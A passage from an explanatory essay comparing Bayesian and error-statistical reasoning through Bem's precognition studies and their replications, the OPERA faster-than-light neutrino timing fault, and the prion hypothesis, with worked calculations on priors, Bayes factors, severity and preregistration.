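| 5. Preferring unpleasant pictures shown later | 100 | 53.1% | 0.014 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 6. Repeat of 5 | 150 | 51.8% | 0.037 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 6. Rejecting erotic pictures shown later | 150 | 48.2% | 0.039 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
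| 7. Rejecting neutral pictures shown later | 200 | 49.1% | 0.096 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 8. Recalling words practised later | 100 | 2.27% | 0.029 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 9. Repeat of 8, with more practice | 50 | 4.21% | 0.002 | 5.9 | 12 |

These p-values are one-tailed, meaning they count only departures from chance in the predicted direction. Two-tailed p-values would be twice as large, and Experiment 8 and both separate tests in Experiment 6 would then miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

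### Two priors for the size of the effect

The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues reanalysed the results for the same issue of the journal. To calculate a Bayes factor, they needed a prior for how large the effect would be if it existed. Psychologists often measure an effect by its average size divided by the spread among participants. They used a standard default prior, a curve with very long tails, which gives half its probability to effects larger than 1 on this scale. The three tests in Experiments 6 and 7 then favoured chance by a factor of three or more. Only Experiment 9 favoured an effect by at least that factor, and the other tests gave only weak evidence either way.

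Bem and the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson replied that nobody expected effects as large as those the default prior makes likely. That prior gives a probability of 57 percent to effects above 0.8, which counts against precognition when the observed effect is small. Earlier studies of this kind had mostly reported effects of 0.2 to 0.3. Bem, Utts and Johnson proposed a narrower bell curve, centred on zero, with a 10 percent chance of an effect above 0.5. This raises every Bayes factor in the table, and several tests that had favoured chance now favour an effect.

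Bem and his co-authors were right that the default prior was a poor description of what anyone expected. But the choice of prior matters mostly when the experiments are analysed one at a time. If all nine measure a single effect of unknown size, the combined Bayes factor in favour of an effect is more than ten million under either prior, so luck alone is not a believable explanation for the whole set.

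A Bayesian who gives precognition a prior probability of one in a trillion can still doubt it after a Bayes factor of ten million, which raises the probability to only about one in 100,000. But by the same calculation, a few more sets of results like Bem's should convince that person, and few sceptics would accept that. Most would suspect the experiments, and the calculation so far leaves out the possibility that the experiments are flawed.

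### The replications

Bem offered other researchers the software to repeat his experiments. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists eight attempts, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. Three of the eight repeated Experiment 9, with 150 participants in total and a combined p-value of 0.83.

Bem and other researchers reached the opposite conclusion by pooling many more studies. *Feeling the Future: A Meta-Analysis of 90 Experiments* reports a small average effect of 0.09 and a Bayes factor of about 5 billion. For the independent replications alone, the effect was 0.06 and the Bayes factor was 3,853. Pooling reduces random error but doesn't remove bias that the studies share. If many of them used flexible analyses, or if failed studies were less likely to be included, that bias could produce a very large Bayes factor even without precognition.

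The Transparent Psi Project was designed to remove this doubt. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes how 29 experts agreed on a protocol for repeating Experiment 1. Fifteen of them favoured Bem's interpretation and 14 opposed it. Bem took part. The team preregistered the study by publishing the hypothesis, the analysis and the rules for stopping before they collected any data. They also wrote the conclusion for each possible outcome in advance. During the study, the software sent each result straight to a public archive that recorded every change, and outside auditors checked the work.

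Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people, about twenty times as many as Bem had. In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, participants chose correctly 49.89 percent of the time. With the narrow prior that Bem, Utts and Johnson had proposed, the result was now about 72 times as probable under chance as under precognition. In error-statistical terms, the claim that the true rate is below 51 percent passes with a severity above 0.999. The test was much less able to detect tiny effects. Kekecs and colleagues calculated that if the true rate were 50.2 percent, their procedure would wrongly support chance more than half the time.

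In a larger follow-up, *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 26,483 people. In the first, participants found the erotic pictures 49.48 percent of the time, slightly less often than chance. The researchers had not predicted this, so they tested it in a second study with 127,000 trials. The rate was 49.65 percent, with a p-value of 0.013. The effect did not recur in the third study, which had 217,800 trials and a rate of 50.07 percent.

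| Study | Trials | Correct | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bem, Experiment 1 | 1,560 | 53.1% | 1.3 |
| Transparent Psi Project | 37,836 | 49.89% | 0.26 |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% | 0.26 |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | 0.14 |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.11 |

### An improbable claim or a poor test

The second of these studies shows how the two diagnoses differ. The researchers had fixed the hypothesis in advance and used strict controls, so flexible analysis is not a plausible explanation for the result. Most scientists would still have doubted it, because unconsciously avoiding pictures that a computer has not yet chosen is as improbable as finding them. Walleczek and colleagues themselves think a false positive is more plausible, partly because the third study failed. Their other reason, that no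 accepted theory could explain such an effect, is a judgment of prior probability.

A Bayesian can use the first study to form a prior for the size of the reverse effect. The second study then favours that effect over chance by about 9 to 1, far too little to overcome a serious initial doubt. After the Bayesian updates the expected size, the third study favours chance by about 60 to 1. An error statistician reaches the same conclusion without a prior for precognition. Mayo recalls Fisher's warning that one isolated small p-value is not enough, and that scientists have demonstrated a phenomenon only when they can design an experiment that rarely fails to show it. Nobody has designed such an experiment for precognition. But before the third study, someone following Fisher's rule could only wait for more evidence, while a Bayesian could already explain why betting on the effect would be unwise.

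Bem's own article, however, shows signs of flexibility in how he ran, analyzed and reported his experiments. He wrote that he had set a minimum of 100 participants for every experiment, yet Experiment 9 had 50. After 100 sessions of Experiment 2, he changed how the computer selected unpleasant pictures, ran 50 more sessions, and combined them all because the results before and after the change did not differ significantly. He tested several personality traits as predictors of success, and most predicted nothing. He also mentioned a small failed experiment that he had left out of the main results, and said that he had, as is usual in psychology, tried and discarded many procedures while preparing the studies.

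Larger experiments also tended to have smaller effects. Experiment 9, with 50 participants, had the largest effect (0.42), and Experiment 7, with 200, had the smallest (0.09). Selecting significant results produces this pattern, since a small study reaches significance only when its observed effect is large. Bem instead attributed the large effect in Experiment 9 to a practice exercise he had added, and the small effect in Experiment 7 to his decision, which he later regretted, to show the pictures openly instead of flashing them too briefly to notice.

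Bem also tried to show that he had not picked the analysis that worked. For the reaction times in Experiments 3 and 4, he reported the results with two cut-offs for slow responses and two ways of transforming the data, and all the versions agreed. This is reassuring about those choices, but not about which sessions to combine, when to stop collecting data or what to leave out. Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) blames questionable research practices for the results and treats the later replication failures as indirect confirmation. The failures are good evidence that the effect does not exist, but they cannot show which practices produced Bem's results.

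Mayo illustrates the general problem, known as data dredging, with a clinical trial that finds no benefit from a treatment. The researcher then searches the data by age, sex, employment and medical condition, and tries different measures of benefit, until some group of treated patients has done better. If a researcher checks 20 independent groups at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64 percent when the treatment does nothing. Mayo compares the researcher to a marksman who fires first and then draws the target around a cluster of bullet holes.

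Mayo's objection to relying on a low prior applies here too, because the search affects the test's ability to find errors, not the claim's plausibility. Suppose Bem had used equally flexible methods to show that practising words *before* a memory test helps people recall them. The conclusion would be plausible, but the experiment would be just as bad. If psychologists had only the first diagnosis, they would reject Bem's article but keep trusting the same methods whenever they found the result plausible.

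### Putting the selection into the model

A Bayesian can accept all this and reply that the calculation compared only precognition and chance alone, leaving out the possibility that there is no precognition and flexible methods produced the significant results. Bem partly anticipated this when he wrote that, for someone with a low prior, it might be more logical to suspect a hidden flaw than to accept the effect.

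Suppose, to use invented figures, that an experiment has an 80 percent chance of a significant result if precognition is real. If precognition is not real, the chance is 5 percent with strict analysis and 60 percent with flexible analysis. Eight significant results in nine experiments would then favour precognition over chance with strict analysis by about 900 million to 1, but over flexible analysis by only 5 to 1. If someone starts by giving precognition a probability of one in a million and flexible analysis a probability of one in five, flexible analysis is still 40,000 times as probable as precognition after the nine experiments. More results of the same kind would hardly help the case for precognition, so sceptics were right not to expect that they would eventually have to give in.

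The same approach works for the search through 20 groups. Suppose the best group is 2.5 standard errors above zero. If the researcher had named this group beforehand and predicted an effect of that size, the Bayes factor would be about 23. If the hypothesis was only that one unspecified group of the 20 would show such an effect, the Bayes factor would be about 1.6. It is smaller because the calculation now includes the other 19 groups, which could also have produced the impressive result.

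Mayo objects to lowering a prior because of how someone ran an experiment. She quotes the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley, who asked why a person's knowledge of a quantity should depend on the experiment used to measure it. The objection is fair against lowering the prior after noticing the search, but it doesn't apply to the calculation above, which keeps the prior probability of precognition the same and only gives a more complete account of how the data arose.

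However, the Bayesian needed a figure for how often flexible methods produce a significant result when there is no effect. That figure is an error probability, which Mayo says is essential. The Bayesian treats it as a likelihood and Mayo uses it to judge the test, but neither can assess Bem's results properly without it. Her complaint is justified against people who calculate a Bayes factor for the selected hypothesis and stop there. In Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*, the psychologist Brian Haig makes the same point to Bayesians in his field, who often recommend replacing significance tests with Bayes factors.

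### Severity as specific prediction

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) later gave a Bayesian answer to Mayo in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. They agree with Popper and Mayo that severe tests matter, but argue that severity depends on the hypotheses and the design of the experiment. A hypothesis that makes specific predictions rules out more results, so a test of it can be expected to give stronger evidence, for or against.

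In their example, patients receive one of two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder. A vague hypothesis says that treatment A succeeds in less than half of cases and treatment B in more than half. A specific one says that A succeeds in 20 to 30 percent and B in 70 to 80 percent. They compare each with a background model in which all pairs of success rates are equally probable. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of these pairs and the specific one covers 1 percent. For hypotheses like these,

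Bayes factor = share of the posterior probability in the range / share of the prior probability in the range.

The Bayes factor for the vague hypothesis therefore cannot exceed 4, while the specific one can reach 100. Suppose A succeeds with 5 of 20 patients and B with 15 of 20, exactly as the specific hypothesis predicts. About 97 percent of the posterior probability then lies in the vague range and 17 percent in the specific one, so the Bayes factors are 3.9 and 16.5. If the results had been different, the specific hypothesis would have lost support much faster than the vague one.

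To plan an experiment, van Dongen and colleagues average the strength of evidence over all the results that might occur. They measure strength by the size of the logarithm of the Bayes factor, whichever hypothesis it favors. With 20 patients per treatment, the average is 6.32 for the specific hypothesis and 3.14 for the vague one. With 4 patients per treatment, it is 1.61 and 1.25. Researchers can also calculate how often a design would produce misleading evidence. In one example with 36 people in each of two groups, if the effect were real, the experiment would still produce evidence that there is no effect 9.6 percent of the time, and the most likely outcome is inconclusive.

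This account explains well why bold predictions are worth testing, and Popper would have welcomed it. But it does not deal with dredging, because a very specific hypothesis can still come from the data. After Experiment 1, someone could have proposed that students find erotic pictures exactly 53.1 percent of the time. The Bayes factor for this hypothesis against chance is about 19. A specific prediction deserves credit for being specific only if it was made before the data were seen. Van Dongen and colleagues say that researchers should think about the prior in advance, but they accept that once the data are in, the Bayes factor is the same whether or not the test was severe.

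Mayo focuses on this concession. Van Dongen and colleagues propose that a claim has evidence only if the Bayes factor is high enough *and* the test had a low probability of producing misleading evidence. She answers that they cannot require the second condition while holding that the likelihoods contain all the evidence, since a badly designed study with a high Bayes factor would then both count and not count as strong evidence. They could consistently say that the second condition applies only to planning, but then they could not object after the fact to a result obtained by data dredging.

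### One white swan

Both sides use an example about swans. Suppose the claim is that 90 percent of swans are white. If the only alternative is that all swans are black, one white swan refutes the alternative, and the Bayes factor for the claim is infinite. But if the alternative is that fewer than 80 percent are white, one white swan is very weak evidence. Van Dongen and colleagues conclude that one cannot say how severe a test is without naming the alternative.

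Mayo concludes instead that investigators should test a claim against its denial, which here includes every other percentage. The white swan rules out "all black" but is almost no evidence against the other alternatives, such as 30 or 50 percent of swans being white. A Bayes factor can strongly favour the better of two bad hypotheses. If three of ten swans are white, for example, the 90 percent claim still beats "all black" by an infinite factor, although the data are about 30,000 times as probable if 30 percent of swans are white.

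This is a serious problem for anyone who follows the advice to compare two sharply contrasting hypotheses and then reports strong evidence for the better-supported one. A Bayesian who considers every possible percentage of white swans avoids it. If all percentages are equally probable beforehand, seeing three white swans out of ten leaves a probability of only about 3 in 100,000 that more than 85 percent are white. Van Dongen and colleagues could therefore answer Mayo by widening the comparison, though they would then need a prior for every percentage. Their second alternative, "fewer than 80 percent", already widens it somewhat.

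Mayo has an answer to their charge that her account lacks alternatives: within a statistical model, a claim's denial is always available as one. For precognition, this answers only part of the question. A test can decide between "the success rate is above 50 percent" and its denial, "it is 50 percent or less", but a rate above 50 percent would not establish precognition. Bem listed three other explanations: that people read the computer's stored information, that they influenced its choices, or that its random numbers had patterns that happened to match people's habits.

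He addressed the last one by replacing the students with random number generators, which scored between 49.5 and 50.4 percent. Walleczek and colleagues included a similar control. Mayo asks for this kind of separate check, and says that covering every possibility within a model is necessary but not sufficient for severity. But someone had to think of the alternatives before testing them. Here van Dongen and colleagues are right that the strength of a test depends on which rivals scientists take seriously, and the formal definition of severity does not specify those rivals.

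### What preregistration changes

For an error statistician, preregistration gives the p-value its meaning. If the researcher would have tried another analysis after a nonsignificant result, the chance of a false positive is higher than the p-value indicates, and often nobody can calculate it. Fixing the analysis in advance lets researchers know the error probabilities. Mayo accepts some searches through data, such as DNA matching, but only if the researcher can show that the search would rarely have led to a false conclusion.

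The Bayesian case for preregistration is less direct. Under the likelihood principle, if a researcher published all the data and everyone agreed on the priors, preregistration would make no difference to the posterior. In practice, readers see only what the researcher reports, and preregistration helps them judge what is missing. With the invented figures used earlier, a significant result from a flexible study favours precognition by a factor of about 1.3 (0.80/0.60). If preregistration brings the false-positive rate back down to 5 percent, the factor rises to 16 (0.80/0.05). Preregistration also stops researchers from choosing a prior for the effect's size to fit the data.

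So Bayesians have good reason to want preregistration, even though Mayo is right that the Bayes factor alone does not provide that reason. Bayesians and error statisticians still disagree about what to do when researchers break their plan but disclose everything. Error statisticians have to correct the error probabilities or give up on them, while Bayesians can analyse the full data as they stand. The most important case is a decision to stop collecting data early.

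The Transparent Psi Project satisfied both sides by using four tests, one based on error probabilities and three on Bayes factors with different priors. The team would draw a conclusion only if all four agreed at one of five planned checkpoints. The Bayes factors passed the required level of 25 early on, but the researchers continued to the first checkpoint. Kekecs and colleagues added the public archive and the auditors because preregistration alone would not have protected them from suspicion that someone had altered or deleted data during the study. An earlier preregistered replication by Wagenmakers and others had also found no effect. Bem had objected to the choice of pictures in that replication, but he helped to design this study before anyone knew the result.

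## Faster-than-light neutrinos and prions: an unlikely claim that failed and one that succeeded

Psychologists took more than a decade to collect good evidence against Bem's results. Scientists usually have to decide much sooner whether to believe a surprising result, ignore it or spend money testing it. In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Within six months they had found a badly connected cable that explained most of the effect. In 1982 the American neurologist Stanley Prusiner proposed an infectious agent with no genes of its own. Many biologists thought the idea absurd, but he turned out to be right.

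### Sixty nanoseconds early

Neutrinos are particles with very little mass that pass through rock almost unhindered. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent a beam of them 730 kilometres through the Earth's crust to the OPERA detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take 2.4 milliseconds to travel that distance. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have, which would mean they travelled faster than light by about one part in 40,000.

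The random error was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the team put the systematic error at 7.4. Combined in quadrature, these give a total error of 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was six sigma from the speed of light, more than particle physicists usually require for a discovery. Chance alone would produce such an early arrival about once in a billion tries.

OPERA could not time the flight of individual neutrinos. CERN made them by firing protons at a graphite target in 10,500-nanosecond pulses, and any proton in a pulse might have produced the neutrino that reached Italy. The team therefore compared the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos and looked for the time shift that gave the best match. They synchronised the clocks at the two ends with GPS receivers and atomic clocks, and measured the distance to within 20 centimetres. They analysed the data blind, leaving out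 the final timing corrections until the end so that nobody could steer the analysis towards an expected answer.

The team had spent months looking for a mistake, and they did not claim a discovery. They wrote that they would continue to search for "possible still unknown systematic effects", and they deliberately offered no theoretical interpretation. CERN invited other physicists to examine the work and repeat it.

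Hardly any physicists believed the result. Chang Kee Jung, a neutrino physicist at Stony Brook University, said he would bet his house on a systematic error. The British physicist Jim Al-Khalili promised to eat his boxer shorts on live television if the result held up. Strassler (2012), in *OPERA*, could not recall talking to a serious scientist who thought it likely to be correct. Strassler explained that such experiments are very difficult, that this result was especially implausible, and that most shocking results turn out to be wrong.

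The physicist Giovanni Amelino-Camelia (2012), in *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science*, estimated the odds against OPERA at ten thousand to one. Experience with earlier shocking results accounted for a factor of about a thousand, and the rest came mainly from conflicts with other measurements. In 1987, for example, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached the Earth a few hours before its light. If they had been as fast as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to be, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The star's neutrinos had only about a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so it could be that only energetic neutrinos exceed the speed of light, but this required an awkwardly adjusted law relating speed to energy.

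Andrew Cohen and the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow added that neutrinos moving that fast would lose much of their energy on the way by creating electrons and positrons, but OPERA had detected many high-energy neutrinos. Amelino-Camelia considered arguments of this kind strong but not conclusive, because they depended on the assumption that faster-than-light neutrinos would make one frame of reference special, and some theories avoid that assumption.

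### A repeat with the same cable

Critics suspected an error in the statistical matching of neutrinos to proton pulses. *Phantom of OPERA* (2011), a post on the physics blog Resonaances, suggested using shorter pulses, and CERN soon did so. The new pulses lasted 3 nanoseconds and came 524 nanoseconds apart, so the OPERA team could match each neutrino to its pulse. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) described the new run as an opportunity to falsify OPERA's claim. By early November the team had 20 usable neutrinos, which arrived on average 62 nanoseconds early.

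The repeat ruled out a mistake in the statistical matching, but it relied on the same clocks and cables. In December the team re-measured the delay in the 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the GPS time signal down to the detector, and found it was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By February they had traced the difference to a connector that was not properly screwed in. Too little light reached the receiving circuit, which therefore registered the signal late. This set the underground clock back, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive early.

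The team also found that the detector's clock ran slightly fast, which partly offset the first fault. After they corrected for both, the neutrinos were only 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a random error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8.

The team could confirm the main fault without measuring the speed of any neutrino. This matters because one might otherwise object that they had searched for faults until they got the answer everyone expected. When they reconnected the fibre properly, its delay returned to the 2006 value. Physicists also compared the arrival times of cosmic-ray particles that had crossed both OPERA and LVD, a neighbouring detector, and found that OPERA's clock had been off between 2008 and 2011 by an amount that matched the anomaly.

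New measurements also gave no sign that the neutrinos had travelled faster than light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported that seven neutrinos from the short-pulse beam, measured with another detector at Gran Sasso, had travelled at the speed of light. CERN ran the short-pulse beam again in May 2012. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) then reported no departure from the speed of light, with an uncertainty of about 3 nanoseconds.

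### Why strong data can point to a mistake

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes had already explained why a rational person might doubt a six-sigma result. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his book on probability, discusses a reported experiment in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards, with a one in five chance of getting each right. Chance would give about 7,420 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, with a standard error of 77. She reportedly made 9,410, nearly 26 sigma more. If the only alternative to chance is telepathy with exactly the observed success rate, the Bayes factor in favour of telepathy is about 10¹³⁶.

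Jaynes still did not believe in Stewart's telepathy, because chance and telepathy were not the only possible explanations. The experimenters might have made mistakes in their records or left out her bad days, she might have used a hidden mirror, or someone might have invented the data. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Each could produce the reported score as easily as telepathy could, and he considered each more probable beforehand. As with flexible analysis in Bem's case, a more spectacular score makes chance less credible but mainly raises the probability of deception.

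The same calculation works for OPERA, with invented but reasonable numbers. Suppose a physicist gives faster-than-light neutrinos a prior probability of one in a million and generously assumes they would certainly produce the observed shift. She gives an unknown timing fault a prior of 1 percent, and thinks such a fault would have a 5 percent chance of causing a shift of this size and direction.

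| Explanation | Prior | Probability of this shift | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-light neutrinos | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.2% |
| Unknown timing fault | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 99.8% |
| Chance alone | 0.99 | 0.000000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.0002% |

The result makes faster-than-light neutrinos about 2,000 times as probable as before, but the physicist should still favour a fault by 500 to 1. Collecting more neutrinos with the same equipment would not change these odds. The short-pulse run would have changed them slightly by ruling out mistakes in the statistical matching. If those mistakes accounted for half the prior probability of a fault, the odds would fall to 250 to 1.

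The odds would have changed much more if another laboratory, with its own clocks and cables, had found the same shift. If the first result was due to a fault, the second laboratory would need its own fault that happened to give the same shift, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. The odds would go from 500 to 1 in favour of a fault to 4 to 1 in favour of faster-than-light neutrinos. A physicist who started at one in a billion would need two such replications. So evidence can persuade even someone with a very low prior, provided that the new experiments do not share the old one's faults, as they might if the laboratories synchronise their clocks by the same GPS method.

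Jaynes drew the same lesson from his own experience. He and a colleague had developed a way of analysing signals that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. At first, other scientists found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans than that the method worked. Jaynes and his colleague gave away their programs so that doubters could try the method on any data they liked, and scientists eventually accepted it.

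Physicists sometimes set a higher sigma threshold for implausible claims. *Discovering the Significance of 5σ* (Lyons, 2013) calls this a "subconscious Bayes' factor" and suggests a threshold above eight sigma for faster-than-light neutrinos. That threshold would not have been a reliable safeguard. With unlimited data, OPERA's random error would have shrunk to almost nothing, leaving only the estimated systematic error of 7.4 nanoseconds. The result would then have reached 8.2 sigma even though the cable was still loose.

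Lyons also reports a more useful suggestion from the physicist Bob Cousins, which is to ask how large the systematic error would have to be to reduce a result to five sigma, and whether an error that large is plausible. OPERA's systematic error would have had to grow only from 7.4 to 10 nanoseconds.

### What OPERA had tested

On Mayo's account, OPERA's data supported the claim that something other than chance made the recorded times early, which passed with a severity very close to 1. The claim that the neutrinos outran light did not pass a severe test, because a timing fault would have produced the same records. *Speedy neutrinos, unrushed science and detective stories*, an article in the statistics magazine *Significance*, also points out that a statistical test can show that something other than chance affected the results, but not whether it was new physics or a measurement error.

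The OPERA team had checked their timing more thoroughly than most experimenters do, but they had not tested the assumption that the delay in the fibre stayed the same. They had measured the delay in July 2006 and June 2007 and given it an uncertainty of one nanosecond. The neutrinos arrived between 2009 and 2011, so these measurements could not have revealed a connection that came loose after June 2007.

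An error statistician could have identified this gap without assigning a probability to faster-than-light neutrinos. The American experiment MINOS had already provided a hint about where to look. It reported a weak sign of faster-than-light neutrinos in 2007, and *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* notes that the largest systematic error in MINOS came from the delay in the optical cable that carried GPS time down to its detectors. The Bayesian calculation combines every possible fault into a single figure of 1 percent, which is enough for placing a bet but doesn't help anyone find the loose connector.

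But in October 2011 nobody had found the fault, and physicists still had to decide how seriously to take the result. The error-statistical verdict, that the claim had not passed a severe test, applies equally to many claims that later turn out to be true. Jung could not have decided whether to bet his house from that verdict alone. He needed to judge how often careful experimenters overlook something and how probable it was that relativity would fail in this way.

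*Epistemology of Experimental Physics* treats the choice between accepting a result and examining the equipment further as one of the main decisions that philosophers should explain. Physicists do not make this choice evenhandedly. They accepted the ICARUS result, based on seven neutrinos, much more readily than the OPERA result, based on 16,000. On the Bayesian account this was reasonable, because the ICARUS result agreed with a great deal of other evidence. But error statisticians have reason to worry about this uneven scrutiny, because experimenters who look for faults only when they dislike a result will miss the faults that produce results they like.

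### An infection without genes

In her blog post *Kuru* (Error Statistics, 2011), Mayo discusses an unlikely hypothesis that survived this kind of scrutiny. Kuru is a fatal brain disease that was once epidemic among the Fore people of New Guinea. Its victims lost the ability to walk and then to swallow, and their brains came to look spongy. The Fore ate their dead to honour them, which spread the disease. *An annotated history of kuru* reports that the practice ended in 1960, that nobody born since then has developed kuru, and that the last case was in 2009.

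The American physician Carleton Gajdusek transmitted kuru to laboratory primates in the 1960s, showing that it was infectious. It resembled scrapie, a disease of sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which strikes about one person in a million each year. Most researchers expected to find a slow-acting virus. Every known infectious agent contained nucleic acid, the DNA or RNA that carries genes and lets an organism or virus reproduce, and nobody knew how a protein could copy itself.

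The radiobiologist Tikvah Alper found in the 1960s that scrapie tissue remained infectious after radiation that should have destroyed the nucleic acid of any ordinary virus. Strong heat also did not reliably make the tissue harmless. In 1967 the mathematician John Griffith sketched several ways a protein might multiply without genes of its own, but these proposals attracted little support.

Prusiner spent years purifying the scrapie agent. In 1982 he reported that treatments that damage proteins made it less infectious, while treatments that damage nucleic acids generally did not. He named the agent a "prion", for proteinaceous infectious particle. He favoured a structure of protein alone, but acknowledged that he could not rule out a small piece of nucleic acid inside.

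Funders and colleagues were wary. While Prusiner was collecting this evidence, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did not renew its support, and his university refused him tenure but later reversed the decision. The US National Institutes of Health paid for most of his research, but he also relied on private money at critical times, including a large grant from the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds.

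The sceptics had good arguments. Even the purest preparations contained about 100,000 protein molecules for each infectious dose, so a few virus particles could have escaped notice. Scrapie also came in distinct strains, a kind of variation that biologists normally explain by genes. The strains caused different patterns of brain damage in genetically identical animals and kept these differences when researchers passed them from one animal to the next.

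### How a sceptic should have changed her mind

Alper's and Prusiner's early experiments severely tested the claim that the agent was not an ordinary virus, since the treatments they used would have destroyed an ordinary virus's ability to infect. The experiments did not severely test the claim that the agent contained no nucleic acid, because a small genome in a tough protein coat might have survived those treatments.

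Later experiments gradually excluded such explanations. In 1985 Prusiner, the Swiss molecular biologist Charles Weissmann and others found that healthy animals carry the gene for the prion protein. This made the hypothesis less radical, because it no longer required an infectious protein to copy its own sequence. The host's cells already produced the protein, and the infectious form only needed to make the normal copies fold into the abnormal shape. In 1989 researchers linked an inherited human prion disease to a mutation in this gene. In 1993 Weissmann's group showed that mice without the gene did not develop scrapie after an injection that killed all the normal mice within about six months.

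These results showed that the disease requires the host's protein, but not that the protein is enough to cause it. A virus might cause the disease, for example, and use the protein to enter cells. To test whether protein was enough, researchers had to make prions from materials that had never been in a sick animal. Prusiner's group reported in 2004 that they had produced the protein in bacteria, folded it into fibres and injected it into mice, which became ill between 380 and 660 days later. But these mice had been engineered to make unusually large amounts of the protein, and critics suspected they might have become ill without the injection.

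In 2010 another group used prion protein produced in bacteria to make prions that infected ordinary mice, but the mixture included RNA. Two years later, researchers at Dartmouth College propagated infectious prions using protein produced in bacteria and a single purified lipid, with no added nucleic acid.

The table shows how a sceptic who initially gave the protein-only hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand might have responded to the results. The Bayes factors are rough, invented figures, and the calculation treats the results as independent for simplicity, but the second column explains why most of the factors are small.

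| Result | How a sceptic could explain it | Bayes factor for protein only | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments that damage nucleic acid fail (1967–1982) | A small genome in a tough coat | 10 | 1% |
| Healthy animals carry the gene (1985) | A virus alters a host protein | 2 | 2% |
| Inherited disease linked to a mutation in the gene (1989) | The mutation makes people susceptible | 4 | 7% |
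| Mice without the gene resist infection (1993) | The virus needs the protein to enter cells | 5 | 29% |
| Bacterial protein makes engineered mice ill (2004) | The mice would have become ill anyway | 3 | 55% |
| Prions propagate without added nucleic acid (2012) | Undetected contamination | 50 | 98% |

This sceptic would still have had doubts in 1997, when Prusiner won the Nobel Prize. A colleague who accepted the same Bayes factors but started with a probability of one in fifty would have reached 89 percent by 1993. Both responses seem reasonable. The last result would have moved the sceptic most because it was the most severe test of the disputed claim. If infection required a nucleic acid, the experiment would probably have failed.

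The strains remained hard to explain until researchers could see how the protein folded. In 2021 they published a near-atomic structure of infectious prion fibres from hamster brains, in which the protein molecules are stacked. Later structures from other strains showed the same kind of stack, but with differences in the folds. This supports the view that the protein's shape carries the information that biologists had expected to find in genes.

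Mayo describes the prion case as a falsification. The hypothesis that all infectious agents contain nucleic acid had "a very good opportunity to be retained" and failed. She grants that the evidence does not strictly contradict it, since some nucleic acid might still play a part. But researchers could produce the anomaly at will, which satisfies Popper's and Fisher's demand for a repeatable effect. She adds that infectious proteins counted against the old hypothesis because it forbids them, not because such events are rare or improbable in themselves.

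This explains well why biologists could overturn a rule that had held for every known pathogen. But repeatability cannot be enough, because OPERA's anomaly was repeatable too. Thousands of neutrinos appeared to arrive early over three years, as did those in the short-pulse run, because a fault that persists can produce the same error each time. Prion researchers convinced their colleagues by getting compatible results from different methods in different laboratories, so that no single fault could explain them all. Mayo's wider account requires such checks, and her remark about kuru is best read with that requirement in mind.

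### When an unlikely hypothesis is worth testing

In the simplest calculation, testing an unlikely claim is worth the cost if

p × d × V > C,

where *p* is the probability that the hypothesis is true, *d* is the probability that the test would reveal it if it were true, *V* is the value of finding out and *C* is the cost of the test.

Suppose that discovering faster-than-light neutrinos would be worth $10 billion, and that a good independent experiment would have a 90 percent chance of detecting them if they existed. Before OPERA's announcement, when the probability that they existed was one in a million, the experiment would have been worth $9,000. After the announcement, the probability was about one in 500, and the same experiment would have been worth $18 million. Physicists therefore had good reason to pay for a test, even though they had little reason to believe the claim. Re-measuring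 the cables first was even more sensible, because it cost little and had a good chance of exposing a fault.

The original measurement made sense for a different reason, its low cost. Physicists had already built OPERA to study how neutrinos change from one type into another, so measuring the particles' speed required little more than better clocks and surveying. Precise timing was also useful whatever the speed turned out to be.

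The case for funding Prusiner was better. If a correct prion hypothesis was worth $1 billion, and his experiments had a 50 percent chance of revealing it, a probability of one in a thousand justified spending $500,000. After the early results had raised the probability to 1 percent, it justified $5 million. The research would have been useful even if he was wrong, since purifying the scrapie agent was a good way to find a virus. The hypothesis turned out to be very valuable, because prions cause both mad cow disease and its human form. Mad cow disease was first identified in Britain in 1986 and had reached 26 countries by the time the National Academies reviewed it.

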